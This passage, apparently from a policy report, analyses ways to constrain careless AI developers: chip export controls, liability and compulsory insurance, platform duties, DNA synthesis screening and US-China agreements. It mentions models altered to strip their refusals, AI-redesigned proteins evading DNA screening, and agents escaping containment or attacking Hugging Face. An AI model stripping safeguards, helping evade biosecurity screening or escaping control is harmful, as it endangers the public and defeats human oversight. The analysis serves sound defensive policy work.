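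These results assume that customers pay for safety. That is reasonable for medical software that makes mistakes in patients' notes, but much less so for the risk that a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, since the hospital can't see that risk and wouldn't bear most of the harm. If customers paid nothing for this kind of safety, neither company would invest in it without a law, so a weak minimum couldn't reduce it. A strong minimum couldn't raise profits, so companies would have a reason to resist it. The model's findings that a weak minimum can reduce safety and a strong one can raise profits are therefore both weaker for catastrophic risks.

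The model also has only one upstream developer, so it can't show what a careless competitor would do. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The three American laws apply to upstream developers, which in the model is the safer side to start with. The EU imposes duties on both sides, although a July 2026 amendment postponed those for high-risk applications to December 2027 or later. The danger in the model is greatest where a government regulates only the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI, and assumes that the companies supplying it will keep up their own safety efforts.

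### Whether safety rules protect large developers

David Sacks's complaint about "regulatory capture" and Andrew Ferguson's suspicion of companies that lobby for regulation have a real basis, because compliance can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. If a compliance programme costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for one that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. A large developer might therefore welcome a rule that costs it $5 million if its smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

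Some evidence for this comes from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU began to enforce its data protection law in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising. A costly rule can therefore help the largest companies without being designed to.

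Open-weight developers also worry that a rule requiring them to monitor users, or to be able to withdraw a model, would amount to a ban on publishing weights. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

It is harder to show that large developers are behind the existing laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, which fits the objection that safety rules protect large developers. But the bill had broad support, passing the House unanimously with only five senators opposed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with stronger duties, which the governor vetoed. If safety rules mainly protected large developers, those three companies should have welcomed it. Their record better fits the suspicion that large developers accept rules that require little more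 than they already do. According to SB 53, the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry practice.

Legislators have used thresholds to answer the objection that these laws cost small companies too much. A stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Illinois charges only large developers for the cost of running its scheme. A start-up that earns $50 million doesn't have to write a framework or pay for an audit. This makes it hard to argue that these particular laws crush small competitors.

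But the exemption brings back the problem the law was supposed to solve. According to SB 53 itself, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and another law may then be necessary. Kimi K3 can already attack weakly defended networks, regardless of its developer's revenue.

Revenue is a fairly good guide to the risk of everyday accidents, since a company with little revenue usually has few users, but a poor guide to the risk of misuse and loss of control. If every covered developer's models refuse a dangerous request but one exempt developer's model complies, most determined attackers will still get help. An agent that escapes from a small company can do as much damage as an equally capable one from a large company.

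A legislature could instead exempt small developers from the paperwork and make the serious duties depend on what a model can do. The EU already does this in part, because the Commission can apply the EU's strictest duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if it judges the model as capable as those above that threshold. Someone would have to test the model, which is expensive for a small company, but governments could pay. CAISI and AISI already test open-weight models without the developer's help. California could reconsider its own thresholds soon, since SB 53 requires a state department to recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

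Under a test of capability, a start-up whose model turned out to be dangerous might still need security it couldn't afford, or have to keep the model unreleased. The objection about small competitors is therefore partly right, and legislators have to decide whether the competition is worth the risk. They may not be able to make that choice for a developer like Moonshot, because a better threshold in California wouldn't give the state more power over a company in Beijing or retrieve the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

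## Measures for developers that laws and agreements do not reach

When governments can't put duties on a developer, they can put them on the companies that supply chips or DNA, or on insurers and hosting platforms. Moonshot AI can ignore a fine from Illinois, for example, but it needs chips to train its next model, and someone who uses its Kimi K3 model to plan a biological attack needs DNA to carry it out. The effect of these duties depends on which careless developers need those companies, and the burden usually falls on someone other than the developer.

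### Chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so a developer with fewer of them should take longer to catch up. The restrictions have changed over time. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that in December 2025 the government let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% duty, but kept its newer Blackwell chips off the Chinese market. The H200 can still train large modern models.

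Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets these rentals. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

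The rule makes identity checks necessary because a supplier has to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't disclose this, the government presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide applications case by case, so it isn't yet clear how strict the rule will be.

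The limit is low enough to greatly slow the training of very large models. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. At that rate, 750 chips would take a little over four months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but almost eleven years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. A company might be able to rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, though this would work better for running a finished model than for training a large one.

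#### Whether chip controls lengthen the lag

The evidence that chip controls lengthen the lag is weak. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag begin in January 2023, after the first controls, so they can't show how long the lag would have been without controls. Restricted chips may also have reached Chinese developers. Singh reports a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, we can't infer much about the effect of well-enforced controls from the current lag of four to eight months.

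A rough calculation gives some idea of what the new rule could achieve. Suppose Chinese developers' computing power doubles every six months, and the rule removes a quarter of it. That would set them back by:

6 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 2.5 months

If the lag grew from four months to six and a half, the earlier formula implies that the share of machines still unpatched when attackers catch up would fall from 25% to 4% for software that updates quickly, and from 79% to 59% for slow-moving institutions. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the rule stops every rental and that only a lack of computing power holds the followers back. The followers could also learn more from the leaders' outputs, or use Chinese chips such as Huawei's, which have improved since the controls began.

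Chip controls apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot, but not to Mistral or xAI, because they depend on nationality and not on safety. A Chinese developer doesn't get more chips by being careful. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that ByteDance has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI, yet ByteDance faces the same controls as any other Chinese company. The controls may therefore delay a careless developer, but they give it no reason to become more careful.

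Chip makers lose sales, and data centres in allied countries have to investigate their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that some chip designers in friendly countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption because they don't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a $50 million safeguard cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected damage falls by $100 million a year, so a developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster saves money by adopting the safeguard.

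But a company can't lose more than it owns. If the developer has only $2 billion, the safeguard reduces its expected loss by 1% of that, or $20 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". In general, liability makes a safeguard worth buying only if:

c < r × min(D, A)

Here c is the safeguard's cost, r is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, D is the damage and A is what the developer owns. In this example, liability has the intended effect only if the developer owns at least $5 billion.

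Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. If the law required the developer to insure against the full $10 billion, a premium equal to the expected damage would be $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it. Even the $2 billion company would then gain by spending $50 million on the safeguard. It would also pay for the risk every year, instead of only after a disaster that bankrupts it.

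But the premium has to depend on whether the developer adopts the safeguard. If the insurer charged every developer $150 million, this developer would save nothing by adopting it. Because the insurer would pay for the disaster, the developer would then have less incentive to adopt the safeguard than with no insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

#### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out two conditions for insurance to reduce harm overall. First, something must be making companies less careful than they should be, such as a lack of assets, a race for market share or the expectation of a government rescue. Second, the insurer must do enough to outweigh moral hazard. It can inspect the companies it insures, charge careless ones more, require companies to pay part of any loss, or refuse to insure them. According to the paper, insurance is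 likely to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where pressure from the companies' own customers is weakest.

Insurers have often failed to do this. Some charged too little in order to win more business, and some helped their customers avoid liability by hiding information. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, therefore doubts that an ordinary insurance market would succeed with AI. He favours a law that requires the major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owns.

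A mutual insurer gives developers a reason to watch one another, since each helps pay for the others' disasters. American nuclear operators are in a similar position. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund his research.

An insurance requirement could bind Mistral or xAI, which need to do business in countries that might impose one, but not a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no assets where the victims live. It could also drive out small companies, because a start-up that earns $50 million a year couldn't pay a $100 million premium. The largest disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay, so the public would still bear part of the risk.

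### Platforms, app stores and large buyers

Many people get AI models through a few intermediaries. A law could require a hosting platform to remove dangerous models or check who downloads them. An app store could refuse an assistant whose developer hadn't passed an audit, and a bank or government department could refuse to buy from that developer.

Duties on platforms could reach people who modify other companies' models, whom California's law mostly leaves out. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face and other platforms host many "abliterated" models, open-weight models that someone has altered to remove their refusals. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics at the University of Staffordshire, says this lets a model answer requests it would have refused but doesn't make it more capable. Defenders say these models help security researchers, but Flick thinks the danger outweighs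 that benefit.

Removing abliterated models from the main platforms would mostly affect people who don't know how to remove a model's refusals on their own. That could still be worth doing if the main worry is misuse by amateurs.

A platform can delete only its own copy of a model, so a later order to remove the weights would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and each had a 0.1% chance of posting it somewhere else, the chance that at least one did so would be 99.995%. A duty on platforms therefore has to apply before publication. Even then, a developer could publish its weights on its own website or in a country without such a duty.

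Large buyers have the most influence over developers that want to sell to them. They could push Mistral or Alibaba to accept an outside audit, but they have little influence over a developer that gives its model away and doesn't need their money.

American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, according to Singh. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using Kimi K3, but not attackers who already have its files. It could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, opposes closing the market to Chinese AI and warns against letting the leading American companies form a "safety cartel".

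### Defences that work whoever built the model

A software fix protects a hospital equally well against an attacker using Claude and one using Kimi K3. In the earlier example, 56% of machines at slow-moving institutions were still exposed after a seven-month lag. If the exposed share halved every three months instead of every six, only 31% would still be exposed. Governments would have to delay attackers by twelve months instead of seven to get the same result. Faster patching would require hospitals to pay for testing and downtime, but it would not require any AI developer's agreement.

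#### Screening DNA orders

Biologists order DNA from commercial suppliers, which build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with a list of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer before making any DNA that matches. An attacker who follows a chatbot's instructions for building a virus will often need to order DNA, whichever chatbot gave the instructions.

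The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have voluntarily agreed to screen orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that these companies have about 80% of the market. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true if most of the other suppliers are small, but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

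DNA companies that screen orders face the same problem as a careful AI developer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. He wants the government to make screening compulsory, which would also remove the advantage of competitors that don't screen.

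A test of 38 suppliers suggests that voluntary screening is weaker than the 80% figure implies. Researchers used the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory to order fragments that together were enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 suppliers shipped them. Consortium members did hardly any better than the other companies, with 12 of 13 shipping the fragments compared with 24 of 25.

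*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* reports that several members noticed the dangerous sequences but sent the fragments anyway, because each one was legal and harmless by itself and they couldn't see what the customer had ordered elsewhere. Several also said that if they demanded proof of authorisation, they would lose customers to less cautious companies. Premise 3 also describes this industry, and the careful companies' example had not been enough to change that.

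#### The state of mandatory screening

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from a certified supplier. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that a government agency has checked. It must also verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

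The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from some limited offline use, new ones must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. The software will report suspicious orders directly to the authorities as well as to the supplier. That might help catch someone who splits an order among several companies, since an investigator could see all the reports together.

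The largest gap is private buyers, because suppliers that sell only to them don't have to screen anything. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but thinks an attacker could still buy many short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older benchtop machines remain in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without making all its DNA from scratch.

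A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close the gap for private buyers by making every supplier screen its orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the combined bill early in the next session. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe a European proposal with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national rule, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the consortium.

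One large country could do a lot by itself by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and any foreign supplier that wanted their business would have to comply with an American law. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. An attacker could still look for a supplier in the other half, so the protection from screening also depends on the least careful supplier. But DNA suppliers are easier to regulate than someone who posts a file, because they ship physical goods to an address.

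AI could also make screening less effective. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies in which AI redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but no longer resembled anything on the list. Suppliers updated their software in response, but it still has difficulty detecting redesigned sequences ordered in fragments.

### Agreements between states

China's government could order DeepSeek or Moonshot to test a model before publishing its weights, or to keep the weights private. No American law can do that. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore impose such requirements on some of the least careful developers without their consent.

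In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

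The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By China's account, they promised to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. At the summit, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks due that month. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

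Chip controls may make these talks harder. The United States announced its new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But the United States could also offer to ease the controls in return for a promise on safety.

#### What each side could verify

An incident channel needs little verification, because a country whose hospitals or power stations are attacked will usually have its own evidence. It does need an agreed definition of an incident, which doesn't exist yet. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States still needs to work on its domestic definitions, since California's might not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

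A promise to test open-weight models before release would be fairly easy to check afterwards. Anyone can download the model and repeat the tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But by then it would be too late to withdraw the weights.

A limit on training would be harder to verify. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and imported chips, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA. Records like these could show how much computing power a country has, but not what its developers are using it for. Finding that out would probably require inspectors inside the companies, and OpenAI has been reluctant to give full access even to American assessors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

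### Which measures depend least on the developer

The table ranks the measures by how little they depend on the least careful developer's consent, starting with those that need it least.

| Measure | Who has to cooperate instead | How the developer or its users could get round it | Main cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and DNA screening | Software users and DNA suppliers | Users could look for an unpatched machine or a supplier that doesn't screen | Testing, delays and checks on customers |
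| Chip controls and cloud checks | Chip sellers, data centres and the countries that host them | Smuggling, small rentals, Chinese chips and distillation | Lost sales and worse relations with China |
| Agreements between states | Both governments | The developer could hide its work from its own government | Whatever each side gives up to get the agreement |
| Duties on platforms and buyers | Platforms, app stores and customers | The developer could publish somewhere else | Fewer models for researchers and defenders |
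| Liability and compulsory insurance | Courts and insurers | The developer could keep its assets and business out of reach | Premiums that small companies may not be able to pay |

The order would be different for loss of control. Patching might slow down an escaped agent, but neither patching nor DNA screening would make a developer contain its agents properly. Insurance could if the developer let the insurer inspect its test environment, because the insurer could charge more if the environment wasn't secure.
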